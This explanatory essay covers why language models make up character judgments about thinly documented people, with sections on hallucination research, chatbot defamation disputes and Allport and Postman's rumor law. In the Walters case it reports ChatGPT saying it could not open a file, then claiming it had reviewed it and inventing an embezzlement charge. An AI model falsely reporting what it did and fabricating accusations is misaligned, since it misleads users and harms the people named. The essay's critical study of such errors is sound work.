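# Why language models make up character judgments about people with little written about them

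## What it means to make up a judgment of someone's character

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. People use chatbots to ask about other people, such as a landlord, a job applicant or someone they are about to meet. If the person is famous, the model's training data usually includes a lot of text about them. If the person isn't famous, the training data may include nothing about them, but the model sometimes still attributes to them a trait, a motive or an offence that no document supports.

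A character judgment is a claim that evaluates a person, such as "she is generous", "he did it for the money", "she can't be trusted" or "he is to blame for the misconduct". A person is thinly documented if the model's training text and any text supplied with the question contain little or nothing relevant about them.

Suppose the only things published about a village choir's treasurer are two local notices. One, in the parish newsletter, reports that the members elected her. The other thanks her for running the raffle at the summer concert. A user gives a chatbot her name and village and asks, "Is she honest?"

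Neither notice bears on the treasurer's honesty, so a careful reply would mention the notices and add that they don't settle the question. But the situation meets both conditions that researchers have long blamed for rumor among people. One is ambiguity, which means that evidence about something people want to understand is missing or unclear. The other is importance, which is how much the matter means to those who talk about it. Here, there is almost no evidence about the treasurer, and the user may be about to lend her money.

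### Four ways to answer badly

The model might invent an event, such as "The police investigated her for fraud in 2019." Chatbots have produced accusations like this about real people. It might state a bare trait, such as "She is evasive." It might borrow a fact about someone else with the same name, such as a woman two counties away whom a court fined for false accounting. Or it might use a group stereotype and answer that volunteer treasurers are scrupulous, so she is surely honest. That answer is also made up, even though it is a compliment.

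In *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, Magnussen and Böhme sort false statements about people along eight dimensions, including fact, identity and inference. Their example of an identity error is a model that merged the terms of two US senators named Grundy, who served a century apart, into one career. Inference errors include stereotypes, such as assuming that Alice is a mother because she is a woman, and traits assigned without evidence, such as calling Bob cruel when there is no information about his character. One error can also lead to another. In another of their examples, Eve kills Alice in a video game, and the model says that Eve is a killer and therefore ruthless.

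Some of these errors are much easier to catch than others. If a model invents a fraud investigation, a reporter can check with the police, since a real investigation would have left records. If it confuses two people with the same name, their ages and addresses will usually tell them apart. When it relies on a stereotype, readers can often see the assumption behind the judgment. "She is evasive" is harder to check because it includes no date, place or witness, and it is hard to think of a document that would refute it. The treasurer can answer a charge of fraud with audited accounts, but if she is called evasive, she can only protest, which may not help.

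Automatic fact-checkers face the same difficulty, and their designers have mostly handled it by leaving such claims out. The usual method is to split an answer into short claims and look each one up. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that earlier tools assumed every claim can be proven true or false. Their tool extracts only claims about a definite event or state and ignores subjective opinions. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) likewise classes personal judgment as unverifiable, along with statements such as "Vanilla is the best flavor." Leaving them out is sensible if the aim is a fair score for factual accuracy. But if such a tool checked the reply "She became treasurer in 2019 and is evasive", it would probably check the date and drop the trait. The reply could then earn a perfect score even though its one damaging claim was never checked.

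The line between opinion and fact is not sharp. *AFaCTA* (2024), a paper on identifying checkable claims, gives the example "MIT is one of the best universities in the world", which may express a feeling or may assert something that rankings and surveys bear on. Similarly, "She is evasive: she refused three times to show members the accounts" contains a claim that can be checked, though *AFaCTA* still counts an opinion derived from checkable facts as an opinion. "She is evasive" is weaker on its own, because it comes with no facts to check.

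### Supported and true

A claim is supported if the available evidence justifies it, whether or not the claim is true. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) sorts claims in a table by whether they are supported and whether they are true. The same table works for claims about the treasurer, with the two notices as the evidence.

| | True of her | Not true of her |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the notices** | "She is the choir's treasurer." The newsletter reports her election, correctly. | "She ran the raffle." The notice thanked the wrong person. |
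| **Not supported by the notices** | "She is honest." She is, but neither notice bears on it. | "She is evasive." She isn't, and neither notice suggests it. |

The table is based on the assumption that words like "honest" can be true or false of someone. This is a modest assumption, since people who have sat on a committee with her for ten years can be right or wrong about whether she is honest.

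The lower left cell is for lucky guesses, which are true but unsupported. Ordinary checking misses them, as an experiment by Wang and Song shows. They gave three models short texts about a named person and asked for the person's occupation, age, country and gender, as far as the text stated or clearly implied them. In one text, the person has joined a community choir and practises every evening. The texts omitted the facts in question, so the only valid label was "cannot determine". When the name belonged to a celebrity, one of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, filled in the celebrity's real occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it did for a synthetic name. Of the labels that the model supplied from memory in this way, 98.6% were correct about the celebrity, though the texts supported none of them.

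The model has no such memory of the treasurer to draw on, so an unsupported answer can be right only by chance, though the chance may be good. If most choir treasurers are honest, a model that called every one of them honest would usually be right, but the user would learn nothing about this particular treasurer.

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, also judge claims by the evidence alone. They study chatbots that build profiles of their own users, and they sort each claim about a user into one of four classes. In the treasurer's case, "The members elected her" is grounded, because a notice reports it. "Some members trusted her with money" is reasonable, because it takes one common-sense step beyond the notice. "She is honest, as treasurers are" is a stereotype, and "She is evasive" is fabricated. They call stereotyped and fabricated claims over-inference, even when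 the claims happen to match the person's true profile. The boundary between a reasonable step and a stereotype is not sharp, and flattering judgments will often fall on it. For example, her election as treasurer is perhaps slight evidence that she is honest.

### Where the answer comes from

A model learns from text by predicting it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's first guesses are close to random. Training adjusts its parameters, a very large set of numbers, a little at a time until the predictions improve. The model keeps no copies of the sentences. OpenAI explains that software may first split the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks.

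This first stage, pretraining, covers trillions of words and produces a program that continues text but is not very good at answering questions. According to OpenAI (2023), GPT-4 at this stage, asked to write a story about a princess, might have just continued the sentence: "…about a princess who loves horses." A second stage, post-training, trains the program to respond to requests. People write sample answers and rate the model's own, and further training on this material makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Post-training can also teach a model to decline requests, and OpenAI trains its models to avoid responding to those for private or sensitive information about individuals.

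When the user asks about the treasurer, the model builds its reply one token at a time, choosing each as a likely continuation of the question and the reply so far. The choice is partly random, so the same question can produce a warm answer one time and a suspicious one another. The model can do all this without any facts about her. Her two notices, if the training text included them at all, will have shifted the parameters very little, and much less than the mass of writing about other treasurers, honest and dishonest. False output is a natural result of this design, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US standards institute, because predicting the next word approximates the statistical patterns of the training data, which can produce accurate or inaccurate statements. Such output may still be avoidable, since training can also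 make "I don't know" a likely continuation.

Some chatbots first run a web search and add the pages they find to the model's input. This helps a lot with a question like "Who is the choir's treasurer?" but may hardly help with "Is she honest?", because the search returns the same two notices and perhaps a page about the namesake who was fined. Magnussen and Böhme point out that a model can correctly retrieve a page that is wrong or out of date, or garble a page that was right. They want researchers to distinguish between these failures.

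### Words for error and for restraint

Researchers usually call a model's false statements hallucinations, but they disagree on what the term covers. Alansari and Luqman's survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), defines it broadly as any fluent content that is factually inaccurate or that external evidence does not support. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) argues for a stricter definition, which counts confident incorrect answers but not answers that admit uncertainty. Its audit of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. If a model confidently calls the treasurer honest without evidence and happens to be right, that is a hallucination under the broad definition but not the strict one. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless its definition is stated. The broad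 definition is more useful for character judgments because often nobody can establish the truth.

Confabulation is a term from clinical psychology. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) describes Henry, a man with memory impairments who says he has been married for four months when he has been married for thirty years. Asked how he has four children, he says they are adopted. This is false, but he isn't lying, because he has filled a gap with something plausible and believes it. In the wider sense, confabulation is filling a gap in knowledge with an invented answer and presenting it as knowledge, with no intent to deceive. Bortolotti prefers definitions based on missing evidence rather than falsehood, since a person without the evidence may still say something true by accident. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, a paper on the theory of memory, supports this view with the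 argument that the same process can produce a true story or a false one.

*Confabulation* (2024) notes that an advantage of using the word "confabulation" for models is that it doesn't suggest they perceive anything. The word is still borrowed from human psychology, and its technical uses vary. NIST uses it for any false content presented confidently. Kim and colleagues use it only for errors that a model repeats, with no sign of doubt, under every rewording of the question they try.

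How much information a model has about someone depends partly on entity frequency, which is how often a person or thing appears in training text. Outsiders can seldom count this directly, so they estimate it from document counts or Wikipedia page views. Wang and Song chose their celebrities by page views over a year. The treasurer, like almost everyone else alive, has no Wikipedia page, so her frequency by that measure is zero.

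A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so claims it holds at 70% confidence should turn out right 70% of the time. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) train a model to attach a confidence to each claim in a long answer so that it can leave out the doubtful ones. In their illustration, an unverified date in a biography gets a confidence of 0.3. The training depends on marking claims right or wrong, which they do with Song and colleagues' checker, and they require every claim to be objective and independently verifiable. "She is evasive" would not qualify, because there is nothing to calibrate it against short of asking people who know her.

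Leaving out a claim is a form of abstention, which means declining to answer, or to make a particular claim, because one doesn't know enough. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, uses the word more broadly to include refusals on grounds of harm. It also counts replies like "I can't answer the question, but I suppose…" as partial abstention. Such a reply does little to restrain a character judgment, because the user will remember whatever follows "I suppose". *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models abstain when they should, also counts pointing out a fault in the question as abstention. One such fault is a false presupposition, an untrue assumption built into the wording. For example, "Why did the choir dismiss her?" contains one if the choir never dismissed her.

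Nearly all the measurements behind these terms concern facts such as dates, birthplaces and occupations. Sun and colleagues come closer to measuring character judgments, but they count invented details in user profiles rather than moral verdicts on named private people. Magnussen and Böhme found very few documented cases of false statements about real people and call for a dedicated benchmark. The claim that models will malign obscure people is therefore an inference from their factual errors about such people, and it needs testing case by case. The inference has some support, since models produce both kinds of statement by the same word-by-word prediction and with the same lack of evidence. But companies also train models to be careful with questions about private individuals, and that training may affect "Is she honest?" more than "Where was she born?", so a model could always get the treasurer's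 birthplace wrong and still never call her a thief.

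## False accusations that chatbots made about real people

Chatbots have falsely told users that real people committed fraud, rape or murder. Some of those people went to court or to a regulator, and their filings are the best record of what the chatbots wrote. But most of the filings are one side's account, and none of the five main disputes described here has gone to trial.

These disputes also don't show how often chatbots make false accusations. To take action, a person must find out about the false answer and have the money or backing to pursue it. Someone whom a chatbot merely called evasive would probably never find out. Disputes therefore tend to involve well-known people and serious accusations. Three of the four people in these disputes have public careers, and only one, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, has little written about him.

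### Crimes that never happened

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian from Trondheim with no public role. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime, according to the complaint that noyb (2025), a privacy organization in Vienna, filed for him with Norway's data protection authority. When he asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", the reply described him as the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who were found dead in a pond near their Trondheim home in December 2020. According to the reply, he had murdered them, had tried to murder his third son, and had received 21 years in prison, the longest sentence in Norway. The reply also claimed that the case had shocked the nation.

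ChatGPT invented the murders, but it got Trondheim and Holmen's three sons right. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reported that the sons' ages were right too, though the complaint claims only that the age difference was close. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* called it unclear how the answer came about. Perhaps a page in the training data mentioned his family, or ChatGPT may have guessed. The name sounds Norwegian and Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so the city would be an easy guess, though three sons would be harder. Many people also ask chatbots about themselves, and someone falsely accused in an answer that got their city and children wrong might dismiss it. The answers that reach a regulator are therefore likely to be the ones that came close by accident.

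On either explanation, nobody has identified where ChatGPT got the murders, and noyb names no real crime that it might have confused with Holmen's life. One guess is that the question itself led the model to produce a crime. Texts that explain who somebody is are mostly about people who have done something notable, and an ordinary man with no office or achievement gets into them mainly as a victim or a culprit. ChatGPT's reply began by calling Holmen an individual who "gained attention due to a tragic event", and after those words a terrible story was the likely continuation. Nobody has tested this guess on his case. If it is right, even a neutral question about an obscure person carries some risk of prompting a false accusation.

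noyb based the complaint on the accuracy principle in European data protection law, which requires companies to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data. It asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and it suggested a fine. By then ChatGPT had begun searching the web when users asked about people, and it had stopped calling Holmen a murderer, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). noyb wasn't satisfied, because the false information might remain inside the model. When it had complained earlier about a public figure's wrong date of birth, OpenAI had replied that it could block data on certain prompts but couldn't correct it.

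No regulator has ruled on Holmen's complaint. noyb argued that Norway should handle it because OpenAI's Irish office had no real power over ChatGPT, but the Irish regulator took over as lead authority. noyb still listed the case as pending 20 months after filing it. Italy's regulator did find in November 2024 that OpenAI had breached the accuracy principle, among others, and fined it €15 million (Chiara, 2025). The Court of Rome annulled that decision in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

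Mark Walters, by contrast, hosts two nationally syndicated American radio shows about gun rights, so plenty of text about him exists. In May 2023 his friend Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had just filed against Washington state's attorney general. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the conversation from the chat log. This is the defendant's version, but it cites the log message by message, so readers can trace how the accusation developed.

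Riehl first pasted in sections of the lawsuit, and ChatGPT summarized them accurately. He then opened a new conversation, gave it the document's web address but none of the text, and asked what the defendant was accused of. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and couldn't read the file. Riehl sent the address again with no other text. ChatGPT apologized, said it had reviewed the document, and described a suit accusing the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, whom it didn't name, of embezzlement. When Riehl asked once more whether it could read the file, it said yes and named Mark Walters as the person accused of embezzlement.

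The model hadn't seen the document, but the address contained the foundation's initials and the word "Complaint", and Riehl had mentioned a defendant. A treasurer who steals is a familiar figure in disputes inside nonprofits, so the model could easily supply that role first and a name later. Walters had never managed the foundation's money, but he had acted as a spokesman for it, which probably put his name close to the foundation's in the training text. This explanation is inferred from the order of the messages, and nobody has traced it inside the model. If it is right, the large amount of writing about Walters didn't protect him, because none of it concerned the question at hand and some of it made the model more likely to name him.

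When Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, ChatGPT made one up, with a case number that belonged to an unrelated case. Riehl objected that the reply had nothing to do with the file, and ChatGPT replied that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint against Walters. Yet when Riehl and Walters entered the same messages word for word the next day, ChatGPT did not repeat the accusation, which seems to have been one of several answers the model could have given. A private person falsely accused this way might therefore never be able to show a court what a landlord or an employer had read.

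Riehl sat on the foundation's board, had a press release about the real lawsuit, and knew that his friend Walters had never been treasurer. He testified that at one point he still suspected ChatGPT might be describing a different lawsuit against Walters, one that wasn't public. He searched online for embezzlement claims and phoned the head of the foundation, who told him that the whole thing was made up.

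Judge Tracie Cason of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, finding that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position couldn't have taken the output as stating "actual facts". AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) recounts that ChatGPT's responses had included warnings that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge cutoff was before the lawsuit began. OpenAI had also warned Riehl repeatedly about errors. Cason found that OpenAI wasn't at fault either, because knowing that a program can make mistakes isn't negligence and Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. Walters had also conceded that he suffered no harm. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman thought the case so weak that it teaches little about stronger ones.

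### Crimes that belong to someone else

Other accusations attribute a real crime to the wrong person. The accusation against James Keene is probably one of these. Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs and was sentenced to ten years. He agreed to help the FBI gather evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, in return for a pardon. A court eventually convicted Hall, and Keene's conviction was expunged. Keene's memoir about this became the television series *Black Bird*.

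Jimmy Keene alleges that in May and June 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely stated that he was in prison. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the judge's account of the claims. One overview allegedly stated that he was serving life without parole for murdering three women, and another that he was in a prison in Butner, North Carolina. The searches were "Jimmy Keene net worth" and "Is Jimmy Keene still alive". Each overview cited a Wikipedia page that contained none of the false statements.

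Google's model may have confused the informant with the killer. Hall and Keene appear together in almost every account of the story, so a summary that loses track of who did what can easily attribute one man's actions to the other. The judge's account doesn't give Hall's sentence or prison, so this remains an inference, but it explains the accusation better than pure invention does. If so, being written about can increase the risk of a false accusation. A court reporter faces the same risk because his name regularly appears alongside other people's crimes.

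In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let Keene's claim go forward on three of the four overviews. He didn't allow it on the fourth, which stated that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking", because that is close to what Keene had pleaded guilty to. Google argued that it warns users about mistakes, but Durkin said that the two sides disputed whether any warning had appeared and that he couldn't settle this yet. He also rejected Google's comparison with Walters's case, because someone who looks up a man's net worth wants facts and has no particular reason to distrust the answer. Durkin thought that the links to Wikipedia made the overviews look like summaries of checkable facts, so that many readers would see no need to look further.

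Keene alleged in his amended complaint of October 2026 that the error had come back, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). He says another overview mentioned the life sentence in Butner in June 2026, about a year after he first complained. He has not yet proved any of this.

The people in Keene's case probably belonged to the same story, but a model can also merge two people or companies that have nothing to do with each other. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft, alleging that its Bing search engine had combined him with Jeffrey Leon Battle, who was convicted of conspiring to levy war against the United States. The court sent the dispute to arbitration, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, so there is no public ruling on the error.

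A Munich court ruled on a mix-up that harmed two publishing companies rather than people. Users who searched for one of the companies and the word "scam", which Google's own autocomplete suggested, got an AI Overview saying that the company was known for dubious business practices. Moody (2026), in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, reports that the court found Google's system had confused the publishers with other companies that were suspect and had drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. The court issued a temporary injunction barring Google from spreading the claims. Search engines have usually not been liable for the pages they list, because others wrote them, but the court treated the overview as Google's own content, for which Google is directly responsible.

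That ruling matters for little-known people because a chatbot can confuse a person with someone else even if nothing has been written about that person. This can happen when someone with a similar name, or in the same line of business, has a bad record. The choir's treasurer runs this risk because her namesake was fined for false accounting.

### A well-documented man

Unlike Holmen, the American filmmaker and activist Robby Starbuck has had a great deal written about him, but Google's systems allegedly accused him anyway. The Delaware judge's opinion in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) lists 22 statements that Starbuck attributes to Google's AI between August and October 2025. They include accusations of rape, a supposed conviction for assault, and a claim that he shot a man in the leg with a 9mm handgun. Two of them involve an ex-wife who doesn't exist. Starbuck says the system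 also made up the sources it cited. Google doesn't contend that any of the statements are true.

Google disputes how the accusations against Starbuck came about. *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reports that Google told the court he had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate, and that his lawyer called this argument victim blaming. The opinion records the AI's alleged statements but not the prompts that produced them. This is a serious gap because a loaded question can lead to an accusation that a neutral one wouldn't. However, Starbuck alleges that two strangers approached him with false claims from Google's AI, and that one of them believed he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

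The riot appears in four of the 22 statements, so it looks less like a random error than the accusation against Walters does. Starbuck had already sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot placed him at the riot, and the two sides settled four months later. News reports about that suit repeatedly mentioned him alongside the riot, if only to say that he wasn't there. Google's models may have learned the association without the denial. Nobody has shown that this happened, but extra documentation could make a false accusation more likely in this way.

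In July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the suit. The decision is little evidence of whether Starbuck is right, because at this stage a Delaware court takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and considers only whether he could possibly win. Starbuck said that Google's AI had generated statements that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had an engineered bias against him. Google replied that he could hardly call the system a habitual liar and then rely on its word. Adams let both statements stand for now because they might be true. But a chatbot has no obvious way of knowing how many people received a false answer, so the figure may be made up, like the shooting.

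Starbuck, a public figure, must prove what American law calls actual malice, meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known about the false answer in advance. Starbuck may have better evidence, because he sent letters to Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements appeared. He says Google had notice and did nothing, but the court hasn't seen the letters and doesn't know which statements they mention.

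So a large amount of writing about a person doesn't prevent false accusations. These cases don't show whether obscure people are more or less safe, because three public men with lawyers aren't representative of everyone else.

### Why the law treats a conviction and a character trait differently

Defamation law protects people against false statements that damage their reputation. In the United States, a statement can be defamatory only if readers could reasonably take it as stating facts about the person. The false claim that a court convicted Keene of murdering three women clearly meets this test, because a conviction is a matter of fact. "He is evasive" usually counts as an opinion.

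There are good reasons for the distinction. To rule on whether someone is evasive, a judge would have to decide how open people ought to be. Readers also tend to treat an opinion as one person's view and give it less weight than a report of a crime. And if people could be sued for every harsh opinion that a court didn't share, few would dare to criticize anyone.

An opinion can be defamatory if it implies false facts. The US Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that adding "in my opinion" to an accusation doesn't protect the speaker from liability. If a neighbor says "I think she's a liar", listeners may assume he has caught her lying, and a court can ask whether he did.

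This could matter a lot for chatbots. Unlike a neighbor, a chatbot has never met the treasurer, so a user who reads "She is evasive" may well take it as a summary of what other people have written. On that reading, the sentence falsely implies that there are reports of her evasiveness. Durkin's point about citations gives the argument some support, since a trait with a link beside it looks like the result of research. The Munich overview is another example. Saying that a company is "known for" dubious practices judges the company and also implies a record of complaints against it, but the complaints were about other companies.

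Still, none of the five disputes is about a character trait alone. A company sued because its chatbot called someone "evasive" would reply that the word is too vague to imply any particular fact, and under the present rules that defense would probably succeed. It would probably also succeed for most of the unflattering things that chatbots wrote about the journalist Kevin Roose after he published an unsettling conversation with Bing's chatbot.

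Even a private person who got past the opinion rule would face other obstacles. American defamation law requires that someone other than the victim receive the statement. Holmen had asked about himself, and his complaint names nobody else who saw the answer, so data protection law suits his case better. For some grave accusations, traditionally including serious crimes, a plaintiff needn't prove a specific financial loss. That exception often doesn't cover remarks about character, and the treasurer would have to show a specific loss, for example that a landlord turned her away because of the remark. A private person can often win by proving negligence instead of actual malice, which would give her an advantage over Walters and Starbuck, but Walters's case shows that negligence is also hard to prove.

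Data protection law doesn't require a third reader or a lost tenancy, but it is hard to apply to judgments of character. A regulator can order a company to correct a wrong date of birth because the right one is on record, but no record shows whether someone is "evasive". The treasurer could ask the company to delete the judgment because nothing supports it. Holmen's complaint won't settle whether her request would succeed, because his concerns a murder conviction, which is a matter of fact. The treasurer would also have to know what the chatbot had written about her, and the landlord has no reason to tell her.

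## Ambiguity and importance in wartime rumor research

In the 1940s, the American psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed the best-known explanation of when people make damaging claims about one another without evidence. They argued that rumor depends on ambiguity and importance together. If models invent claims under the same conditions, a chatbot should be especially unreliable about someone as little written about as the choir's treasurer when a user badly wants a verdict on her.

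Allport and Postman developed the idea during the Second World War. Their 1945 paper, reprinted in Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), starts with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. The attack mattered to nearly every American, and hardly anyone was sure how much damage it had done or what would follow. Rumors spread that the fleet was "wiped out" and that Hawaii had fallen. When a coal ship sank by accident near the Cape Cod Canal, New Englanders spread a rumor that an American ship had been torpedoed with thousands of nurses aboard.

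According to Allport and Postman, ambiguity can arise because there is no news, because the news conflicts, or because people distrust the news they get. Distrust mattered most after Pearl Harbor, because the government had published a report of the losses and many people thought it was hiding the worst. On February 20, 1942, Allport and Postman asked roughly 200 college students whether the losses were greater than the report stated, and 68% said yes. Three days later, President Roosevelt denied the rumors in a radio speech. On February 25, they asked a similar group the same question. About two thirds of the students who had missed the speech still thought the losses were greater, compared with about 44% of those who had heard or read it.

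This suggests that reducing ambiguity weakens a rumor. But the survey measured how many students believed the rumor, not how often they repeated it. The students had also chosen whether to follow the speech, and those who did may have already trusted Roosevelt more.

### What the multiplication means

Allport and Postman soon turned the idea into a formula, which they called the basic law of rumor:

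R ~ i × a

In the formula R ~ i × a, R is the amount of rumor in circulation, i is importance, a is ambiguity, and ~ means "varies with". *A Model to Measure the Spread Power of Rumors* (2020) stresses that the two factors are multiplied instead of added, so there is no rumor if either is zero. Its example is a presidential election, where the winner matters a great deal but there is nothing left to guess once officials announce the result.

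The scores below are invented to show how a product differs from a sum. Importance and ambiguity each run from 0 to 10.

| What people might talk about | Importance | Ambiguity | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the treasurer is honest, among people about to lend her money | 8 | 9 | 72 | 17 |
| Who won an election, after a result that everyone accepts | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Which shoe the treasurer puts on first | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
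| Whether the choir will move its rehearsals | 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 |

If the factors added up, the last three subjects would produce equal amounts of rumor. If they multiply, only the rehearsals produce any.

The product also predicts that, where neither factor is zero, each factor matters more when the other is high. If importance rises from 2 to 8, the product rises by 6 when ambiguity is 1 (from 2 to 8) and by 54 when ambiguity is 9 (from 18 to 72). The sum rises by 6 in both cases. A proper test therefore needs at least four conditions, with high and low importance at both high and low ambiguity.

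Even that test would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows what one unit of importance is. Switching to a logarithmic scale can make a product look like a sum, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The prediction about zero doesn't depend on the units, but a case of exactly zero is hard to find. If people gossiped about the treasurer's shoes, a defender of the law could always reply that the shoes must have mattered to them a little.

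Allport and Postman adapted the formula from Douglas McGregor's 1938 work on what influences people's predictions of social events, rather than deriving it from counts of rumors. The law therefore began as a conjecture that applied ideas about individual judgment to how much groups talk. Two decades later, the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani wrote in the encyclopedia article *Rumor* that nobody had demonstrated the exact relationship, though he thought the formula included the important variables.

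### Tests of importance

The best-known field test, *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion* (Schachter and Burdick, 1955), took place in a girls' school. The principal abruptly removed four students from their classroom, and the researchers planted a rumor linking them to some missing examinations. The situation was unclear to everyone, but it mattered more to some students than to others. The students who cared more spread the planted rumor and speculated far more, producing new rumors of their own.

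The students passed the rumor on without any distortion, which surprised researchers who had seen stories become distorted in laboratory chains of retelling. So the students for whom the matter was important invented more, but still accurately repeated what they had heard. The experiment is more relevant to chatbots than most rumor research because it concerned possible misconduct by four identifiable people, and some of what the students said was newly invented.

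Schachter and Burdick's experiment doesn't show whether importance and ambiguity multiply or add, though, because it compared high and low importance only where ambiguity was high. Both a product and a sum predict more rumor there when importance rises. To tell the two apart, they would have needed another group of students who got a full and believable explanation from the principal. If importance had made little difference in that group, that would have been good evidence for multiplication.

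Shibutani describes another case involving someone's reputation. A community worker was trying to set up a nursery school in a housing project when a rumor spread that the worker was a communist. Leon Festinger and his colleagues found that 62% of people with children aged one to five had heard it, but only 28% of other residents had. This fits the law, because a nursery school matters more to parents of small children. But those parents probably also meet one another more often, so they might have heard any rumor sooner.

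*Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (2015), however, reports that Scanlon in 1977 and Jaeger and colleagues in 1980 found that people spread the rumors they considered least important more than other rumors. One explanation, from Steele, Smith and McBroom's *Consumer Rumors and Corporate Communications* (1999), is that people may hold back a rumor that could have serious consequences because others will resent them if it turns out to be false.

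The two sets of findings may be compatible. In the school, the importance of the event varied, whereas the later researchers asked how important people thought a particular rumor was. An important event can make people eager to talk, while the gravest accusation about it makes them cautious. A student might speculate freely about why the four girls had gone but hesitate to call one of them a thief. If importance can both encourage and discourage people from passing on rumors, multiplying by a single number for importance is too simple. The evidence on ambiguity is more consistent. Steele and colleagues report that people pass on more rumors when a situation is more uncertain.

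### Anxiety and belief

The law has no term for how people feel, although Allport and Postman thought that rumors spread because they explain and relieve emotional tension. Jamuna Prasad had earlier studied rumors after the great Indian earthquake of 1934 and concluded that anxiety is necessary for rumors. Dunn and Allen (2005), in *Rumors, Urban Legends and Internet Hoaxes*, note that he also named uncertainty, importance and belief, and that many later researchers ignored him.

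*Anxiety and Rumor* (Anthony, 1973) tested the role of anxiety with four groups of eight people, classed as high or low in anxiety by their scores on a standard questionnaire. Anthony gave each group a rumor through one well-placed member. The groups rated the subjects of the rumors about equally important, but the anxious groups passed the rumors on more. The formula would not predict that difference unless the anxious groups also found the evidence more ambiguous. With only four groups, though, one unusually talkative group could have greatly affected the result.

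The people in Anthony's groups were already anxious, so they may have differed in other ways too. A later experiment created anxiety among students waiting to retake an examination orally. Half watched a classmate fail, while the other half went over easy sample questions. Those who watched the failure repeated rumors more eagerly. They repeated rumors that would increase their anxiety as often as rumors that would reduce it, which counts against the idea that people pass on rumors for relief.

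The psychologist Ralph Rosnow used findings like these to revise the law. In his account, rumor comes from a combination of general uncertainty, personal anxiety, belief in the rumor and a personal stake in the outcome. He replaced ambiguity, a property of the evidence, with uncertainty, a state of mind. The two can differ because someone can feel certain on very poor evidence.

For *Corporate rumor activity, belief and accuracy*, DiFonzo and Bordia (2002) surveyed senior communications executives at Fortune 500 companies and heads of public relations firms about rumors they had dealt with. Uncertainty seemed to make people anxious partly by reducing their sense of control. Importance seemed to affect rumor activity through anxiety, which suggests that importance alone isn't what makes people talk. For example, news of possible layoffs matters to employees, so it makes them anxious, and their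 anxiety makes them talk. The order of causes is an inference, because the survey relied on respondents' own experience of each episode.

Belief may matter more than anxiety in whether people pass on a rumor. Pezzo and Beckstead (2006), in *A Multilevel Analysis of Rumor Transmission*, studied rumors after two frightening events, a college student's sudden death from meningitis and the sniper shootings around Washington, DC. They mainly compared different rumors that the same person had heard, which reduced the effect of some people being more talkative than others. In both studies, people were much more likely to pass on rumors they believed. How anxious a rumor made them typically had no overall effect, though in the sniper study anxiety about the situation itself did.

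According to Steele and colleagues, Rosnow thought very anxious people pass on a rumor whether or not it seems true. Pezzo and Beckstead found instead that whether people believed a rumor mattered most for the rumors that caused the most anxiety.

More recent work suggests that belief also affects what people share. *Belief-consistent information is most shared despite being the least surprising* combines a study of Twitter with two experiments. In one experiment, people read made-up evidence that risk takers make good firefighters, or that they make bad ones, then decided whether to share a new message on the subject. They were most willing to share messages that fit what they had just come to believe, even though those messages told them little new. *Factors Influencing Rumour Re-Spreading in a Public Health Crisis* examined how middle-aged and older people spread a COVID-19 rumor about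 rinsing the mouth with brine. Anxiety increased the spread of the rumor partly by making people believe it.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

Shibutani saw rumor as a way for people to solve a problem together, whereas the research so far treats it as something that individuals pass on. When people can't get reliable news, they pool what they know, drop details that don't fit and settle on the most plausible account. He thought this was a normal part of social life, and that the result is often fairly accurate if people aren't too excited. The corporate survey gives some support to this view, since more rumor activity went with more accurate rumors.

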